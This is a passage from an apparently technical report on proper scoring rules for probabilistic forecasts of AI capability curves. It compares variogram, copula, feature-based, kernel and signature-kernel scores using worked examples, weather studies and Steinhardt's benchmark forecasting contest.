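X is a random path from the forecast, the wᵢⱼ are weights that the organiser chooses, and p is the order of the score. Allen (2023) notes in *Weighted scoringRules* that people often use p = 0.5, as the score's inventors recommend. Taking the square root reduces the influence of very large gaps.

In the two-date example, with a weight of 1 and the pair counted once, the average square root of the gap is 0.55 in reality and 0.98 in forecast P. A perfect forecast has an expected score of about 0.055. P adds (0.98 − 0.55)², or about 0.18, which makes its expected score more than four times as high. Q adds nothing because its levels are too high by the same amount on both dates, so the error cancels in the gap.

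The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who is three doublings too high on every date, or one who is far too confident, can still get the best possible expected score. Suppose the level will rise by either 1 or 4 doublings between two dates, with equal probability. The average square root of the rise is 1.5, which is the square root of 2.25, so a forecaster who is certain of a 2.25-doubling rise does just as well as one who states the true probabilities. A predicted fall of 2 doublings also gets the same score as a predicted rise of 2.

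The two-date example also overstates how strongly this score reacts to dependence, because its levels are standardized and have no trend, whereas AI capabilities have a strong one. Suppose the standard deviation on each date is one doubling and the expected growth between the dates is three doublings. The gap between the two levels is then almost always positive and fairly large, so the average of its square root hardly depends on the correlation. P adds only about 0.002 to a best possible score of 0.017, a 13% increase, compared with more than 300% without the trend. Adding a known trend doesn't affect the log score or the energy score in this way.

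An organiser can restore most of the sensitivity by publishing a reference trend in advance and subtracting it from the outcome and every forecast path before scoring. The scoring rule stays proper, but the method works less well if actual growth is very different from the reference trend.

The variogram score needs few paths. In Ziel and Berk's simulations, which used order 1, it worked relatively well with 16 or 32 paths, while the energy score often needed about a thousand. It is therefore a reasonable choice for hand-drawn curves, provided the levels are scored separately.

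### Scoring levels and ranks separately

Ziel and Berk also constructed scores that rate the marginal distributions and the copula separately, then multiply the results:

combined score = (sum of the marginal scores for each date) × (score of the copula)

The marginal part can be the CRPS. The copula part applies a rule such as the energy score or the variogram score to ranks instead of levels. Ziel and Berk conclude that the product of the two parts is strictly proper if each part is strictly proper and the marginal distributions are continuous.

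The score multiplies its marginal and copula parts because the marginal part, the CRPS, has a unit, while the copula part uses ranks, which have none. If the parts were added, switching from hours to minutes would make the marginal part count 60 times as much. When they are multiplied, the switch multiplies everyone's score by 60 and leaves the order unchanged. The Dawid–Sebastiani score can't serve as the copula part because it can be negative, and multiplying by a negative number would reward bad marginal forecasts.

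With the energy score as the copula part, P's expected result is about 6% worse than the best possible and Q's is 48% worse, so wrong levels are still penalized more than wrong dependence. With the variogram score of order 0.5 applied to the ranks, P's result is about four times the best possible, while Q's is still 48% worse. The choice of copula score therefore largely determines how heavily wrong dependence is penalized.

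These figures assume that the scorer knows the outcome's true ranks. Using each forecaster's own ranks instead can reward errors in the level as well as ranges that are too wide. The log score shows how, because it splits exactly into a marginal part and a copula part:

−log f(y) = −Σ log fᵢ(yᵢ) − log c(u₁, …, u_H)

Here c is the density of the forecast's copula and uᵢ is the outcome's rank according to the forecast for date i. Q's marginal part is 1.00 nats worse than a perfect forecast's, but its copula part is 0.47 nats better. Because Q is too high on both dates, the outcome tends to have a low rank on both, which looks like strong dependence. In the log score the two parts add up to the correct loss of 0.53 nats, but a separate copula score computed this way would rate Q above a perfect forecast.

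Ziel and Berk correct the ranks across many forecast periods and multiply the average marginal score by the average copula score, rather than averaging the products. Both steps require many outcomes, and even then they brought little benefit. In the three-date spike simulation, the product of the CRPS and the copula energy score identified the true model, but with weaker test statistics than the plain energy score (2 to 6, compared with 4 to 14). With nine dates, the product no longer distinguished the true model from a forecast with the same marginal distributions and independent dates, while the energy score still did.

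### Bigger penalties, but not faster detection

The table compares the rules that can score a single curve. The last two columns show how many independent curves are needed for the average penalty to reach two standard errors, assuming exact scores.

| Rule | Best expected score | P adds | Q adds | Curves to detect P | Curves to detect Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 5 | 16 |
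| Joint log score | 2.01 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 5 | 16 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 0.34 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 5 | 16 |
| Variogram score, order 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.18 | 0 | 5 | never |

P's penalty ranges from 4% of the best score to several times that score, but detecting it takes about five curves under all four rules. This agrees with Ziel and Berk's defence of the energy score. The choice of rule does change which mistake the score penalises more heavily, and so who is likely to win when one competitor has better levels and another has better dependence. Even so, in a direct contest under the log score, Q's average lead over P would take about 80 curves to reach two standard errors.

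P is also an unusually bad forecast. In a more realistic disagreement, two people both expect progress to be persistent, but one uses a correlation of 0.8 and the other uses the correct 0.9. The first person's expected loss is only 0.10 nats under the log score, and detecting it takes about 54 curves.

### How often each rule picks the right forecast

In their comparison of scoring rules, Marcotte and colleagues took four steps for each kind of forecasting error:

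1. Draw one outcome from a known true distribution, and draw m samples each from the right forecast and a wrong one.
2. Score both forecasts and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the difference.
4. Calculate how often the average difference over n outcomes would exceed a threshold that a useless rule would exceed 5% of the time.

The result is the rule's *statistical power*. A normal approximation gives it as Φ(√n · μ/σ − 1.645), where Φ is the normal distribution function. By this measure, the log score needs eight curves for an 80% chance of detecting P.

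The tests used between 16 and 4,096 variables. Marcotte and colleagues set the size of each of the 19 errors so that the exact log score would detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes. The table gives the power of the other rules for a selection of these errors, using the best number of samples for each rule and averaging across tests with different numbers of variables. Ranges cover errors in both directions and, for the CRPS, two ways of calculating the score.

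| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for every variable | 77–84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Wrong spread for every variable | 45–57% | 61–62% | 78–80% | 31–64% |
| Missing skewness | 26–33% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Missing positive correlation between all variables | 8–9% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| False positive correlation between all variables | 8–9% | 18% | 11% | 29% |
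| Missing correlation within separate pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| One peak where the truth has two | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

None of these rules could adequately replace the log score for judging dependence. The Dawid–Sebastiani score came closest, but those tests used normal data, which suits it perfectly, and it failed when the true distribution had two peaks. The energy score also had little power to detect a wrong spread in just one variable (11% to 28%, compared with 66% to 70% for the variogram score). The CRPS and the variogram score mostly missed different errors, so Marcotte and colleagues suggest looking for good combinations of scores.

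The number of samples mattered most when it was smaller than the number of variables. With up to 32 variables and at least 1,024 samples, the CRPS and the energy score detected a wrong mean in one variable as well as the log score did. With fewer samples than variables, their power to detect the error fell below 20%, and they would have needed about 300 outcomes to match the log score.

Missing correlations were harder to detect. The energy score reached a power of 50% only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 samples. The variogram score depended less on the number of samples but was no better overall. Both would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the log score. Adding outcomes always helps, even after adding samples no longer does. Yet the machine-learning papers that Marcotte and colleagues reviewed typically evaluated forecasts of thousands of values on 5 to 57 outcomes.

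These results look much worse than the five curves needed to detect P because the errors were much smaller. With 16 variables, the missing correlation between all variables was only 0.21. In a separate test with 16 variables, 4,096 samples and 30 outcomes, every rule except the CRPS came close to always detecting the error as the missing correlation grew. The Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores clearly outperformed the energy score only for correlations up to about 0.4. Forecasts of AI progress usually cover few dates and probably involve strong correlations, so they avoid most of these difficulties, but they don't have 30 outcomes to score against.

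Marcotte and colleagues then tested the scores on real data, starting with the output of a network of solar power plants over 12 hours. They fitted a forecasting model, treated it as the truth, and introduced errors that would cost the network's operator money. Removing all the correlations reduced profit by 2.3%, because the operator could no longer spread production across regions with different weather. The CRPS had a power of 5% for this error, no better than chance, while the energy and variogram scores detected it almost every time. Adding a constant to every forecast reduced profit by 5.1%. The CRPS detected this error almost every time, the energy score usually missed it, and the variogram score did no better than chance.

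The success in detecting broken correlations carried over only partly to other data. The energy score's power was 34% on air pollution and 35% on electricity use, while the variogram score's was 30% and 71%. These figures are somewhat too high because reusing the same samples left out part of the random noise. The log score almost always detected each error in all three datasets.

### What dependence adds to weather forecasts

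Two weather studies from 2026 measured how much dependence contributes to real forecasts. Both concern dependence between places or variables, not between dates.

For *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained an AI model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. For each of 184 starting weeks between 2022 and 2025, they generated 500 possible outcomes and compared them with random draws from the same time of year in past years. The AI forecasts had a better CRPS than the historical draws at all four lead times. Their energy score was better at short lead times and not significantly different at long ones, but their variogram score of order 0.5 was worse at every lead time.

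To isolate the effect of dependence, Howard and Barnes shuffled the values at each gauge across the 500 outcomes. Shuffling worsened the AI forecasts' variogram scores much more than those of the historical draws, but it worsened their energy scores barely more. The model had therefore learned something useful about how the gauges move together, even though its overall variogram score was poor. Howard and Barnes conclude that the joint distribution was wrong and that the energy score had not revealed this.

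That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence, because the variogram score also reacts to errors in the marginal distributions. If a model is slightly too high at one gauge and slightly too low at the next, the predicted gap between them is wrong even if the correlation is right. This matters most where the real gap is small. The worst result was for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. A cleaner test would keep the model's values at each gauge and pair them across gauges using the ranks from past years. If the variogram score then improved, that would show the model had the dependence wrong.

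More training data didn't solve the problem in a simplified simulation of the atmosphere. After the equivalent of 170 years of data, the AI model's improvement over historical draws was still larger under the CRPS than under the variogram score. Its variogram improvement was 75% of its CRPS improvement, compared with 91% for a physics-based ensemble with the same spread.

The other study, *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, forecast temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of air pressure at 96 Korean weather stations, 1 to 48 hours ahead. The researchers kept the forecast for each variable and set all correlations between variables to zero. The joint log score got worse by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station, depending on the lead time, while the energy score got worse by less than 1%.

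Those losses are large because the two pressures, one at the station and the other converted from it to sea level, are almost the same quantity. Ignoring the dependence between just two normally distributed variables worsens the score by 2.3 nats only if their correlation is about 0.995. Much of the benefit came from having any sensible correlations at all, since a fixed set estimated from past data scored only 0.4 to 1.5 nats worse than the model's own correlations, which changed with the weather.

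The benefit of including correlations depended on the question. The predicted range for the difference between the two pressures was 9 to 32 times as wide without correlations as with them. Growth between two dates in an AI forecast is similar, because it also depends on how two levels move together. But for the chance of a rare hot and dry spell, the Brier score was up to 4% better without the model's correlations at lead times of 6 hours or more.

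The log score and the energy score sometimes favoured different versions of the model. When the researchers lowered the minimum they had set on part of the model's predicted uncertainty, the log score improved at all six lead times but the energy score got worse at five. Both rules are strictly proper, so a perfect forecast gets the best expected score under either, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders. An organiser should therefore choose the rule before seeing any forecasts, based on which mistakes would matter most to the people using the forecasts.

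## Scoring features of a curve and the curve as a function

An organiser who knows which mistakes matter can score them directly. If a regulator mainly fears a sudden jump in capability, the organiser can find the largest jump on each forecast path. These values form a distribution, which the organiser can score against the largest jump that occurred, using the CRPS.

### One number from each path

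Pic and colleagues prove that this kind of score is proper. Let T be a feature, meaning any rule that turns a path into one or more numbers, and let S be a proper score for those numbers. The new score is

S_T(F, y) = S( T(F), T(y) )

where T(F) is the distribution of the feature across the forecast's paths. The proof is short. Someone who believes that the path follows a distribution G also believes that the feature follows T(G), and S gives the best expected score for reporting T(G). Submitting G does exactly that.

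A weighted sum of such scores is also proper if the weights are non-negative. The features can have different units, though the weights then determine how many doublings count as much as a month. The new score is strictly proper if S is strictly proper and T loses no information, as when T converts every level from hours to doublings. Reducing a five-year path to its largest jump discards nearly all the information in it, so a forecaster could submit nonsense about the rest of the path without affecting their score.

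The organiser has to calculate the feature on each path before averaging, because the average path would smooth out the jumps, as in the earlier example of a breakthrough on an unknown day.

### What each feature detects

Forecasters A and B have the same fan chart but disagree far more about some features than others. The table gives means ± standard deviations, in doublings.

| Feature | A | B | What a score for it ignores |
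|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from year 2 to year 3 | 2 ± 1 | 2 ± 3.6 | An error that is the same in both years |
| Largest yearly gain | 2 on average | 4.3 on average | The year in which it happens |
| Average level over three years | 4 ± 2 | 4 ± 1.2 | Steepness: levels of 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 7 count the same |
| Level 6 reached within three years | 50% | 58% | How far the curve gets past 6 |

If A is right, B's expected CRPS is 69% higher than A's for the gain, but only 4% higher for the average level, about 2% higher for the crossing date of level 6 (counting "not within three years" as year 4), and equal for the level in year 3. The 2% difference would disappear on a record curve, because the marginal distributions would then determine the distribution of each crossing date. An organiser who wants to reward the right dependence should therefore score gains or the time between two crossing dates.

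But scoring monthly gains penalizes a mistimed jump twice. Suppose someone forecasts a jump of three doublings in March, and it comes in April. Their forecast is wrong by three in both March and April, a distance of √18, or about 4.2. Someone who forecast no jump is wrong only in April, a distance of 3, and gets the better score. Pic and colleagues describe this "double-penalty effect" in weather forecasting, where a forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place can score worse than one with no storm. Scoring the largest monthly gain of the year avoids the double penalty, because the March forecast got the size of the jump exactly right.

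Scoring small parts of the curve can also help. Pic and colleagues simulated 500 outcomes on a grid of 20 by 20 points and compared forecasts that differed only in their dependence. The energy score for the whole grid did not significantly detect forecasts that were too smooth or too rough, but the sum of energy scores for small patches did. For an AI curve, the equivalent would be the sum of energy scores for each pair of neighbouring dates. This would ignore dependence between distant dates, such as whether fast progress in 2027 makes fast progress in 2030 more likely.

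### Levels not reached in time

If the record hasn't reached the level when the question closes, the crossing date is still unknown. Throwing out such questions would be a mistake, because it rewards forecasters for assuming that the record will reach the level in time. The hypothetical forecaster from the first section gave chances of 10%, 35% and 60% that the record would pass 320 hours by June 2027, December 2027 and June 2028. If the organiser scores the forecast only when the record passes 320 hours by June 2028, this forecaster does best by dividing each probability by 60% and reporting 17%, 58% and 100%.

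The organiser can instead treat every later date, and "never", as a single date just after the close. The resulting date is still a feature of the curve, so the score stays proper as long as the organiser applies the same rule to the outcome and all the forecast paths. If the record hasn't reached 320 hours by June 2028, and "later" means half a year after that, the CRPS is 0.1² + 0.35² + 0.6² = 0.49 half-years, which is the score for the 320-hour column in the original grid. Forecasters' beliefs about the years after 2028 don't affect this score.

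The position assigned to "later" acts as a weight on the last Brier score. Placing it five half-years after the close would count that score five times and raise the total to 1.93. A large value therefore makes the question mostly about whether the record reaches the level in time, rather than when.

### A benchmark for forecast paths

fps-bench, which Yao and colleagues released with PathFM in October 2026, puts several of these features together. It covers 94 forecasting tasks and gives each forecast six scores:

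- the energy score for the levels;
- the energy score for the first level and the changes after it;
- the variogram score of order 0.5;
- the CRPS for the total, for the maximum, and for the first date on which the series exceeds its recent maximum.

If a series never exceeds its recent maximum, the benchmark records the crossing one step after the last date. Each forecast consists of 32 paths. For models that produce only quantiles, Yao and colleagues used whichever completion gave the best score. They divided each model's average loss on a task by the average loss of a simple method that repeats the last season, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks and scores. The final score is one minus that mean, so higher is better here, unlike in the rest of this report.

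Google's TimesFM-3, which produces quantiles, was the best model at forecasting separate dates. It scored 0.490 on fev-bench, the benchmark's parent, while the larger version of PathFM scored 0.474. PathFM was the best at forecasting whole paths, scoring 0.5458 against 0.5446 for TimesFM-3 with an autoregressive completion. That difference is far from significant (95% interval −0.010 to 0.013), and the order reversed when both models used 32 purely random paths instead of more evenly spread ones.

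PathFM did better on changes, the variogram score and the maximum, while TimesFM-3 did better on levels, the total and the crossing date. A different mix of features would have produced a different winner. The completion mattered much more than the choice between these two models, since TimesFM-3 scored only 0.492 with its best version of independent ranks.

To test whether PathFM had learned anything about dependence, Yao and colleagues kept all 128 values it produced for each date and changed only how they joined them into paths. The original paths scored 0.552, autoregressive pairing 0.532 and independent pairing 0.467. The original paths were better than the autoregressive ones on all six scores, and the overall difference was significant. PathFM had therefore learned something that autoregressive pairing, a standard method, doesn't supply, but autoregressive pairing still achieved about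 three quarters of PathFM's improvement over independent pairing.

A geometric mean is reasonable for losses averaged over many forecasts, but it would be a bad way to combine scores from one AI curve. With Brier scores, for example, a single perfect score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so a forecaster could claim certainty on every question and hope to be right once. Adding the scores avoids this.

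### From a list of dates to a function

Features reduce a curve to a few numbers. It's also possible to go the other way and score the curve at every moment. The energy score then uses an integral as its distance:

ES(F, y) = E √( ∫ (X(t) − y(t))² dt ) − ½ E √( ∫ (X(t) − X′(t))² dt )

This version is strictly proper if the average distances are finite and curves that differ only at isolated moments count as the same. A score for a list of dates is strictly proper only for the levels on those dates. If the list contains only year-end dates, a forecaster who expects every jump in January can get the same score as one who expects every jump in December.

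In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over dates:

∫ (x(t) − y(t))² dt ≈ Σ Δᵢ (x(tᵢ) − y(tᵢ))²

Here Δᵢ is the length of time that date i represents. If the organiser leaves it out, periods with more closely spaced dates count more towards the score. Suppose a five-year question has twelve monthly dates in the first year and one date in each later year. Two forecasters each submit a single curve. The first forecaster's curve is one doubling too high throughout the first year and exactly right after that. The second's is exactly right in the first year and one doubling too high for the next four. Without Δᵢ, their distances are √12 and √4, or about 3.5 and 2, so the second forecaster wins. With Δᵢ in years, the distances are 1 and 2, so the first forecaster wins.

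The integral for a record curve can be computed exactly because the record is flat between releases. The scorer multiplies each squared gap by the time it lasted and adds the results. If a jump of three doublings comes a month later than forecast, it contributes 9 × 1/12 = 0.75 to the integral. On a quarterly grid, the same jump would contribute 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 if a grid date fell in that month and nothing otherwise. The grid estimate is right on average but noisy for a single curve.

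### Kernel scores

The energy score belongs to a large family called *kernel scores*. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two curves are. It must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that for any curves xᵢ and any numbers cᵢ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. The score is

S(F, y) = ½ E k(X, X′) − E k(X, y)

A forecast does well on a kernel score if its paths are similar to the outcome but not too similar to each other. The energy score has the same structure but uses distances instead of similarities, so the signs are reversed. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that the variogram score is also a kernel score.

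Pic and colleagues prove that any score built from a positive definite kernel is a sum of squared errors over a list of features, usually an infinite one. Each error is the difference between the forecast's average for a feature and that feature's value on the observed curve. A kernel is called *characteristic* when those averages are enough to identify the whole distribution, and *Kernel Mean Embedding of Probability Measures and its Applications to Functional Data* (2020) states that kernel scores are strictly proper exactly when the kernel is characteristic.

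For a finite list of dates, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is characteristic. Spaces of functions are harder because they have infinitely many dimensions. The 2020 paper used a theorem from Steinwart and Ziegel's *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (2017) to show that continuous characteristic kernels exist on the usual spaces of curves whose square has a finite integral. *Characteristic kernels on Hilbert spaces, Banach spaces, and on sets of measures* (2022) then added classes of suitable kernels.

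Characteristic kernels differ in how strongly their scores react to a particular mistake. With a Gaussian kernel, the reaction depends heavily on the width σ. The table uses the two-date example again, in which P leaves out a correlation of 0.9 and Q is one standard deviation too high on both dates.

| Rule | Q's penalty divided by P's |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, width 0.5 standard deviations | 1.5 |
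| Gaussian kernel, width 1 | 3 |
| Energy score | 10 |
| Gaussian kernel, width 3 | 22 |

With a very wide kernel, the score approaches the squared error of the forecast's mean path, which is unaffected by dependence between dates. A narrow kernel makes the score more sensitive to dependence, but the score then barely separates bad forecasts from terrible ones. With a width of one doubling, a single-path forecast that is three doublings from the outcome gets 99% of the maximum penalty, so one that is six doublings away gets almost the same penalty. A narrow kernel also relies on forecast paths close to the outcome, which are rare when there are many dates.

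### Comparing curves through nested integrals

The *signature kernel* was designed for paths. It describes a curve by its *signature*, an infinite list of integrals nested inside each other. Treat the curve as a point moving through a plane, with time t as one coordinate and the level x as the other. The first integrals give the total change in each coordinate. The next ones include

∫ ( x(s) − x(0) ) ds

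which is the area between the curve and its starting level. Suppose two curves both rise by four doublings in two years. One gains three doublings in the first year and one in the second, and the other gains one and then three, at a steady pace within each year. Their first integrals are the same, but their areas are 5 and 3. Further nesting gives terms such as half the integral of (x(s) − x(0))², which can separate curves with the same total gain and the same area.

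The signature kernel multiplies matching terms of two signatures and adds up the products. A computer can get the infinite sum without calculating the terms, by solving

f(s, t) = 1 + ∫₀ˢ ∫₀ᵗ f(u, v) ⟨dx_u, dy_v⟩

where x and y now stand for the two paths through the plane, ⟨dx_u, dy_v⟩ is the inner product of their small steps, and the value of f at the end of both paths is the kernel. Issa, Horvath and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial training of Neural SDEs with signature kernel scores*, prove that the resulting score is strictly proper for continuous paths of finite length in a compact set, provided one coordinate only ever moves in one direction. Time does that.

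The signature of a one-dimensional path depends only on its total change, so if time were left out, it could not distinguish two AI capability curves with the same total change. The signature also does not depend on the starting level. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) therefore starts every path at zero, so that the first step records the level.

Issa and colleagues used the score to train models that generate financial paths, such as exchange rates, and it worked better than the other training methods they tried. Dodson and Dutta used it to compare weather models over 15 days, and it mostly agreed with standard scores. One exception was wind speed outside the tropics, where the AI model FuXi did worse than the average of a leading physics-based ensemble on squared error at long lead times, but better on signature distance over long paths. Dodson and Dutta take this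 to mean that FuXi's paths behaved more realistically. That may be right, but the two measures could disagree just because the signature distance covers the whole path from the first day, while the squared error covers one lead time.

The method also has practical problems. In Dodson and Dutta's work, the calculation often failed on maps with thousands of points, and they fixed it with a scaling constant that they couldn't justify theoretically. This should be less of a concern for a single AI curve, which has only two coordinates. But the choice of units can still alter the ranking. Changing from doublings to half-doublings doubles everyone's energy score, which preserves the ranking, but in a basic signature kernel it multiplies each product of terms by four for every level integral it contains.

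### Scaling curves with unplanned measurements

Treating forecasts as functions suits scaling curves because nobody knows in advance how much computation developers will use for their next models. A forecast of capability levels at only 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations is of little use if the next model uses 4 × 10²⁶. Forecasters can instead submit each sample curve as a formula or a program. They can also submit points if the organiser publishes a rule for connecting them, such as drawing straight lines between them with computation on a logarithmic scale.

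When results arrive, the organiser evaluates each sample curve at the amounts of computation developers used, adds the scatter the forecaster specified for individual models, and calculates the energy score from those points. As with dates, uneven spacing affects the score. If three models used close to 10²⁵ operations and one used 10²⁷, equal weighting would give the three similar models 75% of the total weight. Weighting each model by the length of the logarithmic axis that is closer to it than to any other model reduces their combined share to about half.

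A signature kernel can use the logarithm of computation in place of time. Dodson and Dutta point out that including the time coordinate allows forecasts and observations to have different spacing. But a few observations joined by straight lines look much smoother than a forecast path with a hundred points, so it's safer to take only the forecast values at the observed amounts of computation and join those with straight lines too.

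None of this helps if the results influence which measurements are published. If developers publish only the models that turned out better than expected, forecasters score best by predicting an overly optimistic curve. The question should either cover every model above a certain size or say that it concerns only published models.

### How the scale changes the ranking

Changing the scale from percent to log-odds, or from hours to doublings, loses no information, so a strictly proper score stays strictly proper. The change can still alter how the score ranks imperfect forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper scores can rank such forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

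Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 50% on one date and 98% on the next. One forecaster submitted a single path of 60% and 98%, and another submitted 50% and 93%. The energy score of a single path is its distance from the outcome.

| Scale | Forecast of 60%, then 98% | Forecast of 50%, then 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 5 |
| Log-odds | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The second forecaster scores better in percentage points, and the first scores better in log-odds. Percentage points suit someone who cares how many more problems a model will solve. Log-odds are better for judging whether a forecaster understood the underlying growth, but they depend heavily on the last few problems. On a benchmark with 500 problems, going from 98% to 99% takes five more correct answers and changes the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 67%, which takes about 85. A handful of problems with faulty answer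 keys could therefore decide which forecaster wins. A score of 100% also has infinite log-odds, so the organiser needs to cap the log-odds.

The choice of unit also affects some features of a curve. If a time horizon grows from 1 hour to 4, 12 and then 30 hours over three years, the largest yearly gain is the last one when measured in hours but the first when measured in doublings. The date when the record passes a threshold such as 12 hours is the same in either unit.

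### Giving some levels more weight

A change of scale is really a way of weighting levels. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* multiplies the Brier score at each threshold z by a weight w(z):

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz

Allen and colleagues show that the threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives each threshold z a weight w(z), equals the ordinary CRPS after applying a function v with slope w to the outcome and the forecast samples. If v is the base-2 logarithm, w is proportional to 1/z, so a threshold at 10 hours gets ten times the weight of one at 100 hours. If v is the log-odds, the weight at a threshold p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 13 times as large at 98% as at 50%.

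An organiser can also choose the weight directly, for example to count only thresholds above some level. The function v then replaces every lower value with that level. In the first section, samples of 16, 32 and 128 hours and an outcome of 64 gave a CRPS of 2/3 of a doubling. If only horizons above 64 hours count, the samples become 64, 64 and 128, and the score falls to 1/9. For whole paths, the organiser applies v on every date and then calculates the energy score. This score is proper but not strictly proper, since it ignores differences below the chosen level.

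In the benchmark example, if we count only scores above 95% by treating lower scores as 95%, the second forecast becomes 95% on both dates and the outcome becomes 95% on the first date and 98% on the second. The first forecaster's distance from the outcome is then 0 and the second's is 3 percentage points, which reverses the ranking in percent without converting the scores to log-odds.

The weight must not depend on what happened. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) explains that scoring forecasts only when an extreme event occurs encourages people to predict one every time. Someone who sees a 20% chance that the record passes a working month by the end of 2027 would do best to report 100%, because the forecast would be scored only if the record did pass a month. Asking who predicted a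 surprising jump after it happens creates the same incentive. With a threshold weight, the forecast of 100% still gets a bad score if the record stays below a month.

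## What one realised curve can show about a forecaster

A proper score gives honest forecasters the best result on average, but luck averages out only over many outcomes. Each benchmark has only one realised curve, and the curves share causes, because a larger language model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and law in the same week.

### How many observations one curve contains

Suppose a forecaster's errors on n targets all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The average error then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n for independent errors. As evidence of whether the forecaster tends to be too high or too low, the n errors are worth only

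n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Four yearly targets with r = 0.9 count as 4/3.7, or about 1.1. Asking about more dates hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.1. Adding a benchmark helps only if its errors have other causes. If errors have a correlation of 0.9 within each of two benchmarks and 0.6 between them, eight targets count as about 1.3.

The value of r depends on the forecaster's beliefs about dependence between years. Suppose outcomes land above the forecaster's 95th percentile in each of four years. Forecaster A, whose paths keep the same rank every year, gave this a probability of 1 in 20, while forecaster B, who treats the years as independent, gave it 1 in 160,000. A fan chart doesn't show which of these beliefs a forecaster holds, so someone who published only a fan chart can miss on every date and still attribute all the misses to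 a single unlikely event.

A single curve shows more about how well someone updates. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022) reviews an older method from econometrics that takes the variables one at a time. For each variable, the analyst finds where the outcome ranks in the forecast distribution, given the earlier outcomes. If the joint forecast is right, these ranks are independent and uniform. Knüppel and colleagues object that variables often have no natural order. Dates do have one, so four dates give four independent checks of a joint forecast. They also give four checks of someone who forecasts one year ahead and makes each new forecast after seeing the previous result.

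Weather forecasters can be tested on far more data than one realised curve. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (Buchner, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) tested joint forecasts of two wind components on 944 days at 60 German stations. Even if the errors at every pair of stations had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), each day would be worth about two independent observations. If the days were also independent of each other, the total would be almost 1,900.

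### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two best known are MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

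*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The forecast for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%. For MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was about 68%. Both outcomes were far out in the upper tails of the forecast distributions. The other two benchmarks tested vision, and their outcomes fell in more plausible parts of the distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool the model.

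*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH record was 69.6% a year later. The 2021 forecast for June 2025 had been about 52%. Since a record can't fall, the forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all too low by the summer of 2023, mostly because one model, Google's Minerva, had raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% in a single step. The four underestimates for MATH are therefore close to one error. The MMLU error in 2022 was partly the same one, because both benchmarks measure language models and the forecasters had underestimated how fast those would improve.

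Google's researchers happened to release the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If they had released it a day later, the record for that date would have stayed at about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A one-day delay would barely change a score that covers the whole year, like the integral in the previous section.

The forecasts from summer 2022 are better evidence of a second error, because forecasters had seen the first results by then. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt thought this too low at the time, since combining two existing models would already have given 74.2%. GPT-4 then set the record with 86.4%, by OpenAI's figures, which was far outside Hypermind's distribution. Hypermind's MATH forecast did contain the outcome. Metaculus and Steinhardt did well on both benchmarks. The outcomes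 fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

The MMLU outcome was thus above the 95th percentile of Hypermind's crowd forecast two years in a row. For well-calibrated forecasts made one year at a time, the chance of that is at most 1 in 400, so even two observations can be strong evidence of poor calibration when the misses are extreme. But Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part in the first year, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider MMLU forecast would have contained the outcome. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the outcome would still have been above the 95th percentile. Some second-year forecasts may also have been left over from the first year, which would make the two misses less independent.

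The interface can't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had paid a separate group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without such limits, and Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. So there is good evidence of one large, widely shared error in 2021, but much weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI.

### Two larger records

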